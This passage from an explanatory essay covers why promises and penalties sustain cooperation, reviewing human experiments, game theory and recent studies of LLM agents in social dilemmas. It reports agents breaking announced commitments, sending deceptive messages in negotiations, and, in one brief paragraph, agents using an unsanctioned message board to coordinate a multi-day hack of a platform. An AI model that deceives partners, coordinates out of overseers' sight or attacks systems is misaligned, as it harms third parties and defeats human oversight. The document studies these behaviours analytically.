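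For the same reason, the larger figure for talk (1.01, against 0.70 for punishment) does not show that talk works better. The figures come from different sets of experiments, and written messages alone had a smaller effect than punishment. *Institutions and cooperation*, which draws on six decades of research, found that sanctions and communication increased cooperation the most of the nine features it examined.

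### Why people keep promises

Guilt is one explanation for the effect of talk. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested it with a game in which the first player decides whether to trust the second. If the first player stays out, each gets $5. If she goes in, the second player can either take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 five times out of six. A first player who goes in and gets nothing can't tell whether the second player took the $14 or rolled the die and lost.

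A purely selfish second player never rolls. In the experiment, 44% of second players rolled when they couldn't send a message, and 67% did when they could first write to the first player. The share of first players who went in was also higher with messages, at 74% compared with 56%. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people feel guilty when they disappoint what they believe others expect of them, and that a promise raises those expectations. Second players who thought the first player expected them to roll were indeed more likely to do so.

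But people may also dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two motives by switching some partners after they had exchanged messages. The player who had to decide knew about the switch but the new partner didn't, so a new partner who had received a promise from someone else would expect just as much as the original one. If only expectations mattered, the switch should have made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had made a promise kept it to their original partner, but only about half were as generous to a new partner who had received someone else's promise. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake.

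The form of the promise matters too. In *Bare Promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise, which was much less effective than messages players wrote themselves. This may help explain why so few of Charness's students in Barcelona, who could only state an intention, kept to it in a social dilemma.

A conversation can also make people feel that they belong to a group. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988), in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, divided participants into two subgroups and varied which subgroup would benefit from their contributions. Discussion made people more generous to their own subgroup but had little effect on their generosity to the other. If talk had made people kinder or more conscientious in general, they should have been more generous to both subgroups. Pavitt (2018), in *The path to cooperative action during group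 social dilemmas*, treats group identity as one of several mechanisms that talk can activate, along with norms of reciprocity and trust.

People may also use a conversation to judge whom they are dealing with. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 41 of those points (74%) to players' ability to assess how cooperative the other person was and act accordingly. If they are right, much of the benefit comes from cooperative people recognising one another, and promises explain less of it than the experiments on guilt might suggest. However, those experiments used written messages between strangers, which give people much less to judge each other by.

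### Which explanations may not apply to agents and companies

AI agents may lack any or all of these motives. Language models learn from text by people who keep promises and apologise for breaking them, so agents may behave as if they felt bound by their promises. But an agent can write an apology without having any tendency to keep its next promise, and its operator can instruct it to bluff. Only experiments with agents can show how often they keep their promises.

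AI agents may also find it harder to recognise cooperative partners. The participants in He and colleagues' experiment could see and hear each other, while an agent usually sees only text. A dishonest agent can write sincere-sounding text as easily as an honest one. A record of past conduct would be a better guide, if the agent keeps the same identity long enough to have one. A friendly discussion also doesn't necessarily give agents a group identity, since an agent can write "we" to its rivals while pursuing only its operator's goal.

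In companies, the people who make a promise are often not those who must keep it. A chief executive may feel committed to delaying a model until testing is finished, but her successor may not, and investors may press either of them to release it. Vanberg's result suggests that a change of leader matters, because people felt less bound by promises that someone else had made. Employees who believe in a commitment can still defend it inside the company, so guilt and loyalty may have some effect, but we can't assume that they influence a company's decisions as they do a student's in a laboratory.

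The evidence on peer punishment also depends on human psychology. Many participants paid to punish strangers they would never meet again, and Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the likely motive. This willingness to punish largely solved the problem of second-order free riding in their experiments. A developer deciding whether to report a rival may instead weigh the legal costs and the risk of retaliation, and an agent may have no reason to spend its operator's money on punishing anyone.

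## Do AI agents keep to what they have announced or agreed?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in single-round games with no penalty for breaking an announcement. In 56.6% of cases, agents did something other than what they had announced. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. But many of these breaches hurt nobody and some helped everyone, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how far agents can rely on one another.

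### Announcements in single-round games

The agents played six games in groups of three to five. One was the contribution game, with 5 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.5. In another, the agents fished in a shared lake. Shi and colleagues told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and the model then chose its action privately. They asked each model five times about every distinct combination of announcements and used its most common answer.

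Suppose three agents can each catch up to 5 fish. If they catch more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. One agent has announced a catch of 2, and the other two have announced 4 each.

| The agent's catch | Total catch | The agent gets | Each of the others gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 (as announced) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 11 or more | 0 | 0 |

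If the agent keeps to its announcement, all three end with nothing. If it breaks its word and catches 1 fish instead, it keeps that fish and the others keep their catch, which Shi and colleagues call a win-win breach. The models took 72.9% of their chances to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of their chances to gain at the group's expense.

The win-win label is accurate only if the other agents do what they announced. Suppose all three agents announce 2 fish. If two of them keep to that, the third can take 5 without harming the lake, because the total is 9. But the other two can reason the same way, and if all three take 5, they destroy the lake.

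The same breach rate can also reflect different conduct. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke about 83% of their announcements in both the contribution game and a team-project game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. In the team project, every breach by these models helped the agent and harmed nobody. For example, an agent that had announced an effort of 5 when someone else had announced 2 could cut its own effort to 2 without lowering the reward. In the contribution game, every breach by these models lowered the group's total. They apparently withheld their tokens whatever they had announced, since a sixth of the announcements there were to contribute nothing, and an agent that always withheld everything would break the other 83%.

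Other models kept many announcements that they would have gained by breaking, even though nobody could respond afterwards. Such conduct would count against the claim that talk alone is insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept roughly 40% to 50% of its announcements to contribute one or more tokens, and Qwen3-30B kept all of its own. But Qwen3-30B also kept almost all its announcements in the team project, where it could often have done better for itself without harming the group by changing its effort, so it may have been repeating the number in its prompt rather than honouring a promise.

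### Whether agents notice that they are breaking their word

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 breaches. About half of the explanations didn't mention the announcement, but this share varied greatly by model. It was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. About a sixth of all the explanations openly described the act as a breach or reasoned about it strategically. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, then caught 5 and noted that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

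Shi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly maximised their payoffs without reflecting on their promises. The models' explanations fit this conclusion, but they may be incomplete, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning their models display. At least one recorded breach also looks like an error, because Qwen3-30B explained why it should keep to its announcement of 0 fish, but its recorded catch was 5.

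The agents may have ignored their announcements for the simpler reason that they hadn't chosen them. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. Vanberg's participants felt less bound by promises they hadn't made. The prompts also told each agent to maximise its final payout, so an agent that kept to an announcement that lowered its payout was arguably disobeying its instructions. And because each game lasted only one round, an agent could not lose anyone's future cooperation by breaking its word.

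### Announcements that agents write themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, let agents choose their announcements and play repeatedly. The study ran five agents through ten rounds of each of the six games, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, made their announcements in turn, and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

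The agents chose their own announcements but did not reliably keep to them. When all five agents used the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill but 15.3% in the team project. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in the team project but broke 61.9% in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss or everyone suffers. Llama-4-Maverick broke 10.2% in the fishing game and 98.6% in a game about whether to go to a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded. We therefore can't call a model honest or dishonest without saying what it stood to gain.

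In the conditions with the most breaches, the agents had already written in their private plans that they would do something other than what they announced more than 90% of the time. These breaches look more deliberate than those in the single-round games, but the method may have contributed to them. Each agent had to write down its planned announcement and its planned action separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

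In the restaurant game, Llama's agents cooperated almost perfectly even though their announcements were almost always false. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. Each diner gains 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. This is a social dilemma because a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more. GPT-5.2's agents nearly always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, ending with 2 each. Llama's agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 on average.

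Repetition often made announcements more accurate. In the contribution game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke 97% to 100% of their announcements in the first round, but only 1% and 8% by the last two rounds. An agent that announces it will contribute nothing and then contributes nothing counts as honest, so the fall doesn't prove that contributions rose. In the restaurant game, Claude's breach rate fell from 100% to 6% after one round and then settled between 12% and 28%, but the rate for GPT-5.2's agents stayed above 90% for all ten rounds. In the volunteer game, the breach rate for GPT-5.2's agents rose from 10% to more than 30%, perhaps because they learned that someone else would volunteer.

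Agents from different companies may not agree on what an announcement means. When Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. This created gaps in earnings in the first round that were still there in the tenth, even though the agents saw what everyone did. An agent that keeps its word can therefore keep earning less than partners that don't.

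### Deals between rivals

Agents kept their agreements more often in a game where they negotiated deals they themselves wanted. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the board game Risk for four players, each with a secret goal of conquering two regions. Players could negotiate deals in private, such as agreeing not to attack each other, but the rules did not enforce them. Agents using a mix of six models followed through on 70.2% of their agreements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, on 77.7%.

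Human players in the same starting positions followed through on 65.4% of their deals. The difference between people and the mix of models could easily have been chance, and only the difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically significant, so these results don't show that AI agents in general are more reliable than people. The agents' rates aren't directly comparable with those in the announcement games, because a player agrees to a deal that suits both sides at the time and may have had no plan to attack that neighbour anyway.

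Agents that kept more of their agreements were not necessarily more honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mixed group did, but judging by the agents' private reasoning, it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. An agent can keep a non-aggression pact while hiding that it wants its ally's territory. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive where necessary, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, so an operator who cares only about winning would have a reason to give that instruction.

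### Where talk improves results

Talk helped much more when breaking an agreement was likely to hurt the agent that broke it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) had pairs of agents buy materials from a common supply for private projects. For example, an agent might need 3 units of wood and 2 of stone to earn 50 points. In each of four rounds, both agents could send up to five messages before placing their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any material exceeded the supply, both earned nothing.

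Suppose the supply contains 10 units of stone, both agents want 6, and they agree that one will take 6 and the other 4. If the second agent orders 6 anyway, the total is 12 and both agents lose their rewards. Each would prefer the larger share, but once they have agreed how to divide all of a material, neither gains by taking more than its share, so the agreement can hold without an outside penalty.

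The researchers measured the pair's combined reward as a share of the best possible. When the agents' goals conflicted most, talk raised this share from 18.0% to 63.2%, and the proportion of rounds in which orders stayed within the supply from 21.8% to 69.5%. Talk also raised the combined reward, from 56.8% to 87.2%, when both agents could achieve their best individual results together, because they still had to choose compatible plans from several good ones.

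But the pairs found the best joint plan in only 33.0% of rounds when their goals conflicted most, although each model could find it alone when given all the information. Some pairs divided materials equally when unequal shares would have served both projects better. Others accepted the first proposal before learning each other's needs, or repeated an earlier plan that had worked but could have been improved.

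Agents also abandoned agreements in 17.1% of rounds, according to a language model that labelled the conversations. Its labels agreed only moderately with human judgements, so the exact figure is uncertain. In some cases, an agent proposed a split, then calculated its order from scratch without referring to that proposal. In others, it noticed a more rewarding option after its partner had agreed and took that instead. A penalty might deter the second behaviour, but it would do little for an agent that doesn't connect its order with its earlier promise. Reminding such an agent of the agreement just before it acts might work better.

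Giving the agents more information did little to stop them from abandoning agreements. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects from the start, the share of rounds with misunderstandings about the other side fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The pair also became about twice as likely to stick with a poor plan when it could have found a better one.

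### Steadier behaviour is not the same as promise-keeping

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that talk also changed behaviour in a social dilemma. They ran 19,200 pairings of small language models, each lasting ten rounds, across four games and six descriptions of the setting. In half of the pairings, each agent could send one sentence before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and its partner earned 0. Both agents cooperated in 42.2% of rounds without messages and 72.3% with them.

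The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% across all four games. A pair that defected in every round would count as perfectly stable, so the measure doesn't show whether anyone kept a promise. Stability still matters for norms, because agents can hardly form expectations about a partner that keeps changing its behaviour.

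Much of the improvement came from agents no longer switching actions in every round. Without messages, most agents built on two of the four models did this, even in a game where one action was always better, so they weren't responding sensibly to their incentives. Among agents built on the other two models, switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. The result may therefore be weak evidence about larger models that don't switch this way.

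Lorè and colleagues also replayed earlier decisions with different text in place of the partner's message. For Qwen 2.5, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, while irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon 3, the irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message. At least some of the effect came simply from having extra text in the prompt.

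### The fishing simulations of 2024

GovSim, an earlier simulation described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), showed that agents can fail to cooperate because they don't foresee the results of their actions. In one scenario, five agents shared a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit, so if each agent took 10 tons from a full lake, the 50 tons left would grow back to 100. After each month's fishing, the agents saw one another's catches and could talk. Two other scenarios applied the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

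Most of the models exhausted the resource almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Talk reduced overuse by about a fifth. These models are long out of date, so their survival rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the reasons they failed are still useful. The agents sustained the resource significantly better when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. A replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), gives the prompt's wording. It states the largest sustainable catch and warns that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more. The prompt contained no penalty, so some of the overfishing must have come from poor planning.

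Piatti and colleagues also introduced a selfish newcomer after four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months. The number of successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could be chance, but the catches also became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer first took a large catch, and the others talked it into taking less. Here talk worked partly as peer enforcement, much like the scolding in Ostrom's experiment.

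Agents can also use talk to coordinate harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to organise a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Why the results differ

The agents' incentives explain much of the difference. In the restaurant game, an agent gains by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do. In Yao and colleagues' negotiations, an agent that takes more than agreed often loses its entire reward. The theory of cheap talk predicts roughly this difference, but agents don't follow their incentives consistently. Llama's agents cooperated in the restaurant game when they could have gained by defecting.

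Repetition gives agents a reason to care about their partners' reactions. The agents in Lorè and colleagues' games also didn't know which round would be the last, so they could never be sure that a defection would go unanswered. But repetition helps only if agents change their behavior in response. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2's agents gave one another nearly the lowest possible trust scores, yet they kept making false announcements. Once nobody believed the announcements, an agent would have gained little by being honest alone.

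It is harder to tell how much it matters whether agents can see what the others do. In GovSim and the repeated announcement games, every agent could see who had done what. In the conquest game, players saw only the territories they held or bordered and negotiated in private, so they could betray one ally without the others necessarily finding out, yet they kept most of their agreements. None of these experiments compared visible and hidden breaches within the same game, so differences in incentives could explain the pattern just as well.

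Prompts also affected the results. In the single-round announcement games, the instruction to maximise payoffs probably raised the breach rate, though Shi and colleagues didn't test an instruction to keep promises. In Lorè and colleagues' games, the description of the setting mattered. Messages made agents less steady in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and in all five the prompt described a social or team situation. A model that keeps its promises under one operator's prompt may therefore not do so under another's.

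Larger models did not consistently keep more of their promises. In the single-round games, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke similar shares of their announcements, at 63.9% and 66.7%, while Qwen3-235B broke 56.6% and the much smaller Qwen3-30B only 29.4%. But in GovSim, the only models that sustained the shared resource were some of the larger ones. A more capable agent is less likely to deplete a shared resource by mistake, but it may also be better at noticing when it would gain by breaking a promise.

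## What must be in place before a rule can be enforced?

An agent that notices it would gain by breaking a promise may still keep it if it expects a penalty. Its choice depends on how much it would gain, how large the penalty is and how likely someone is to catch it.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the contribution game, an agent that withholds its 10 units gains 6, whatever the others do. Suppose a monitor catches a withholding agent with probability *p* and fines it *F* units. The agent then loses *p* × *F* on average, so a self-interested agent contributes only if *p* × *F* exceeds 6. The fine must be more than 12 units if the monitor catches half of all breaches, and more than 60 if it catches one in ten.

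Larger fines can't always make up for poor detection. An agent that withholds while the others contribute ends the round with 22 units, so it couldn't pay a fine of 60. If the monitor can take only those 22 units, it has to catch more than 6/22 of breaches, or about 27%. A lower rate would be enough only if the monitor could also take the agent's later earnings or its operator's money.

Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to the nuclear arms race. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), deterrence works only while retaliation is likely enough and harsh enough compared with what the attacker would gain. A threat to retaliate only some of the time can be enough, and it can even be easier to believe, because carrying it out harms the threatening party less on average.

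### Penalties that hit the wrong party

A monitor may also fine contributors by mistake. If it fines each contributor with probability *q*, contributing lowers an agent's chance of being fined from *p* to *q* rather than to zero, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > 6. If the monitor catches half of all withholders but also fines a fifth of contributors, the fine must exceed 20 units instead of 12.

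With a fine of 20, those mistakes cost each contributor an average of 4 units a round. That leaves it with 12 of its 16 units, only 2 more than it would have if nobody contributed. Once the monitor fines more than a quarter of contributors, the average contributor loses more in fines than it gains from cooperating, and the group would be better off without the rule unless the fines went back to its members. If *q* is as high as *p*, the monitor can't distinguish a breach from compliance, and no fine gives an agent a reason to contribute.

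### When the penalty is the end of cooperation

Agents that meet repeatedly can deter breaches without fines. They can all contribute until one withholds and then all stop for good, which *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the grim strategy. An agent that considers withholding while the others contribute faces this choice.

| | This round | Every later round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep contributing | 16 | 16 |
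| Withhold now | 22 | 10 |

Withholding gains an agent 6 units now and loses it 6 in every later round. Let *w* be how much the next round counts compared with this one. It may be less than 1 because the agent prefers earlier gains or because there may be no next round. The later losses are worth 6 × (*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …), which equals 6*w*/(1 − *w*). They equal the gain when *w* is one half and exceed it when *w* is larger, so the agent does at least as well by contributing if the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

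Each agent would also carry out the threat, because once the others have stopped contributing, it would get 4 units if it contributed alone and 10 if it didn't.

A known last round undermines this argument. Nobody can respond afterward to a breach in that round, so everyone withholds. Contributing in the second-to-last round then can't protect future cooperation, so everyone withholds there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, cooperation may last longer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work showing that a little uncertainty about what the other player wants can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds of a long game.

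Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If the others notice a breach only after two rounds, the agent gains 6 units twice before it loses anything, so cooperation holds only if the next round counts at least 71% as much as this one. A larger group can also make cooperation harder. The Academy's example is firms that agree to keep their prices high. With two firms, each gets half the profit, and one that undercuts the other takes all of it once and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if the next period counts at least half as much as this one. With ten firms, each has only a tenth of the profit to lose, so the next period must count at least 90% as much.

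False alarms do more harm under the grim strategy than under a system of fines. If the agents wrongly conclude in one round out of ten that somebody withheld, cooperation ends permanently after ten rounds on average. A group that expects mistakes would do better to respond to suspected withholding by stopping contributions for a limited time, or by penalising only the offender.

### Who pays for punishing

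When everyone stops contributing, those who kept the rule lose as much as the offender does. A reprimand or a fine can target the offender alone, but somebody has to deliver it. In the earlier example, the agent delivering a reprimand lost 1 unit, and the reprimand restored a contribution worth 4 units to each of the three agents that had kept the rule. If delivering it meant losing 5 units instead, none of the three would do it alone, although the restored contribution would be worth 12 units to them together.

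Even if giving a reprimand lowers an agent's payoff by only 1, the offender may go unpunished if the three agents can't agree on who should give it. An agent that reprimands gains a net 3 for certain. An agent that leaves it to the others gains 4 if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium the two choices are equally good, so the chance that both others do nothing must be one in four. This means each agent does nothing half the time, and all three do nothing one time in eight. In a much larger group, the chance that nobody acts rises towards one in four. Second-order free riding therefore makes a penalty less likely even when everybody has seen the breach.

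The agents could take turns punishing or appoint one agent to do it, which would remove the confusion. They could also pay a monitor the 5 units, but each would prefer that the others paid, so collecting the money is another contribution problem. A third answer, from the theory of repeated games, is to penalise anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. This works only if the agents can see who has failed to punish. Agents and companies may need such an arrangement more than the people in the punishment experiments, who often punished out of anger.

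### Why penalties need talk

Penalties can hold many different rules in place. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Aumann proved a version of game theory's folk theorem in 1959. He showed that if players repeat a game forever and care only about their long-run average payoff, they can sustain any average result the game allows, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

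In the contribution game, that minimum is 10 units. All four agents could contribute everything and get 16 each, or contribute half and get 13 each. Three agents could also contribute everything and get 12 each while the fourth never contributes and gets 22. This looks unfair, but the three still get more than 10, so the threat that everyone will stop contributing can keep them going if the next round counts at least three-quarters as much as this one. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium too. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that the theory rules out almost no pattern of behaviour over a limited number of rounds. An agent that joins the group therefore can't work out the rule just by asking what rational agents would do.

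People can sometimes settle on the same answer because it stands out. When Schelling asked pairs of people to name a positive whole number and promised both a prize if they matched, most chose 1. But a rule like "test your models properly" has no such obvious meaning, and if parties punish different things, they may deter nothing.

A public signal can settle the choice. In the earlier example of two agents that each preferred their own data format, announcing formats at the same time gave them 0.93 each on average. Suppose they instead choose the format by a coin flip that both can see. If the coin favours the first agent's format, the second agent uses it too, because it expects the first to do so and would earn nothing by using a different one. Each gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, or 1.5 on average, though nothing forces either agent to follow the coin. Game theorists call this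 kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and Aumann identified it in 1974, according to the HET Website.

The signals can also be private. Suppose two agents share a server. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both push ahead, the server crashes and both get nothing. If a public coin flip decides which agent pushes ahead, each averages 4.5. A mediator can do better by choosing at random among three plans (both hold back, only the first pushes ahead, only the second does) and telling each agent only its own part. An agent told to hold back knows the other is equally likely to hold back or push ahead, so it averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by pushing ahead. An agent told to push ahead knows the other will hold back, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by holding back. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

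No signal could make a self-interested agent contribute in a single round of the contribution game, because the agent does better by withholding whatever the others do. But the other agents can use a signal to decide when to punish, if each wants to punish as long as the rest do.

### A public ruling and a joint boycott

In Hadfield and Weingast's model of two buyers and a seller, a public ruling works as such a signal. Suppose the seller charges each buyer 10 and spends 5 on a proper delivery. It can sometimes deliver badly, save the 5 and still keep the price. Each buyer that stays away in the next period costs the seller 5 in profit, which is worth 4 today if that period counts 80% as much as this one. A boycott by one buyer therefore doesn't deter the seller from saving the 5, but a boycott by both does, because it costs the seller 8.

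A buyer loses money by joining the boycott. Suppose it values a proper delivery at 20 and a bad one at nothing, and a seller with no fear of a boycott would cheat it a quarter of the time. The buyer would still gain 5 on average from each purchase after paying the price, so staying away for one period costs it 5 and recovers none of its past losses.

In return, the buyer gets deterrence in later periods. If the public rulings condemned everything this buyer considers a bad delivery, deterrence would be worth 5 a period to it, or 20 in today's terms over all later periods. If the rulings matched its judgement in only half of those cases, deterrence would be worth 10. The boycott is therefore worth its cost of 5 as long as the rulings match in at least a quarter of cases, so a buyer can support a body it often disagrees with. The required share is higher if the buyer doubts that the other buyer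 will join.

This condition accounts for several of the features that Hadfield and Weingast say such a body needs:

- Its rules must be general, so that a buyer can predict how they would apply to cases that haven't come up. "Any delivery more than four days late is wrongful" meets this test.
- The rules must be stable and the body must apply them as announced. Otherwise today's rulings tell a buyer little about its protection tomorrow.
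- The rules must cover the interests of everyone whose help with punishment is needed, because a buyer that the rules ignore has no reason to join a boycott.

The other features keep the buyers from reading the same case differently. The rules must be clear and consistent, and one recognised authority must settle doubtful cases. That authority should be neutral and reason impersonally, so that anyone who applied its rules would reach the same answer and no single buyer could impose its own judgement. It should reason in public and let the parties argue their case, because it can't know every buyer's circumstances in advance.

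Hadfield and Weingast offer neutrality and open argument as interpretations of their model, but don't prove that a body needs them. They prove that such an order can exist, but don't show how a group would reach it.

Rules need to cover the interests of only the people whose help is needed to enforce them. If a boycott by the elite is enough to deter the seller, the rules can ignore the peasants and still work. Likewise, a rule that developers enforce only on one another needs to serve only the developers, even if the public bears most of the harm from a breach.

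### The law merchant

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers see every delivery but disagree about what counts as bad. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, studied the reverse case, in which everyone agrees on what cheating is but only the two traders involved know that it happened. They drew on the law merchant, a body of commercial law that private judges applied in medieval Europe, and on the fairs of Champagne. At those fairs, merchants from distant towns promised one another future deliveries, and a merchant could cheat a partner and then go home.

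In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, so a victim can't retaliate and strangers don't know whom to boycott. A judge who can't force anyone to pay supplies the missing information:

1. Before trading, each trader pays the judge to say whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If neither has, they trade honestly. Otherwise they don't cooperate.
3. A trader whose partner cheats can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it consulted the judge beforehand.
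4. The judge awards damages if the complaint is justified.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay. If it refuses, the judge records this and tells anyone who asks.

The third step gives traders a selfish reason to check their partners, and the checks are what make a bad record costly.

The damages have to be large enough to deter cheating and to repay the victim for complaining. But they can't be larger than the cheat's future trade is worth, or the cheat will refuse to pay and the victim will have no reason to complain. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, the minimum and maximum are both 2. Honest trade earns each side 1 and cheating an honest partner earns 3, so the cheat must lose at least 2. Complaining costs the victim 1, and half the value of anything handed over in settlement is lost, so the cheat must also give up 2 to repay the victim. Consulting the judge costs 0.5, which leaves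 an honest trader 0.5 from each trade. If each trade counts 80% as much as the one before, all future trades together are worth 2, which is the most a cheat will pay to keep them.

A heavier penalty would therefore deter less. The same limit applies to any group whose strongest sanction is exclusion. An operator that can replace its agent cheaply loses little if the agent is excluded, and will refuse to pay more than that loss to avoid exclusion.

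The judge may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. In their solution, the trader expects that paying once would lead the judge to demand bribes forever, so it refuses and skips that trade, and the judge loses a fee. In the example above, this defence works only if the next trade counts at least 83% as much as the current one, slightly more than honest trade itself requires. Milgrom and colleagues thought that stopping a real debtor from paying the judge to hide its record would be even harder.

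The history behind the model is disputed. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review in Truth on the Market, notes doubts that the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. The model still shows that a judge with no power to use force could make a boycott work, but the fairs are poor evidence that this happened.

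Milgrom and colleagues saw a case for state enforcement. In their example, checking partners costs half of what honest trade earns. A state that can seize a cheater's property makes those checks unnecessary, although it has costs of its own and its officials can be corrupt too.

### When the parties agree to overlook a breach

Talk helps a group agree on a penalty but can also help the group cancel one. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) illustrates this with a repeated social dilemma between two players.

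| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two players each threaten to defect forever if either one defects. The first player defects, gets 3 and then suggests that they forget about it. The second player does better to forgive, because both would then get 2 from now on, instead of the 0 they would get if it insisted on the punishment. But if the first player expects forgiveness, the threat no longer deters it.

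The solution is a penalty that benefits the victim. After a breach, the offender has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of 2, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The offender gets −1 instead of 2, so a breach gains it 1 in the current round and loses it 3 in the next. That deters a breach if the next round counts at least a third as much as the current one. The offender also accepts the penalty under the same condition, since refusing would only postpone it. The original threat of permanent defection required the same condition, so in this game the ability to renegotiate doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain.

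*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* showed that, contrary to Farrell's earlier conjecture, cooperation in such games can survive renegotiation through penalties that benefit the punisher.

Agreements are harder to enforce in other situations. Farrell and Maskin considered two firms that agree to keep prices high and share the profit. If one firm gets only a small share, the other can deter it from cheating only with price cuts so deep that they hurt both firms, so the other firm would rather overlook the breach. An agreement that maximizes joint profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least nearly a third of that profit. (In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in the proof of one of Farrell and Maskin's general results and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.) Lopsided agreements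 may therefore be harder to enforce as well as less fair.

The contribution game shows why the form of the penalty matters in a larger group. If the other three agents withheld for a round while the offender contributed, the offender would get only 4 units, but the others would get 14 each, less than the 16 they would get by forgiving it. They would do better if everyone contributed and the offender paid them a fine of 9 units, which would leave the offender with 7 and the others with 19 each. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) describes the same advantage in two-party relationships, where talks before a fine is due don't reduce what the parties can achieve, because the fine goes to the other party.

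A boycott has no such protection. Both buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model lose money while they boycott the seller. If one buyer alone skips the boycott, the other concludes that the first no longer supports the rulings. But if the two could talk, they might agree to skip the boycott this once and keep supporting the rulings afterward. The model's argument about lone defectors doesn't rule out such an agreement.

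A group can also let someone who gains nothing from forgiveness decide whether to penalise a breach. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions governments that leave monetary policy to an independent central banker whose preferences differ from theirs. This works only if the group can't easily take the decision back. If developers set up a body to penalise breaches but could agree to overrule it, they could still forgive one another.

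### The five functions of an institution

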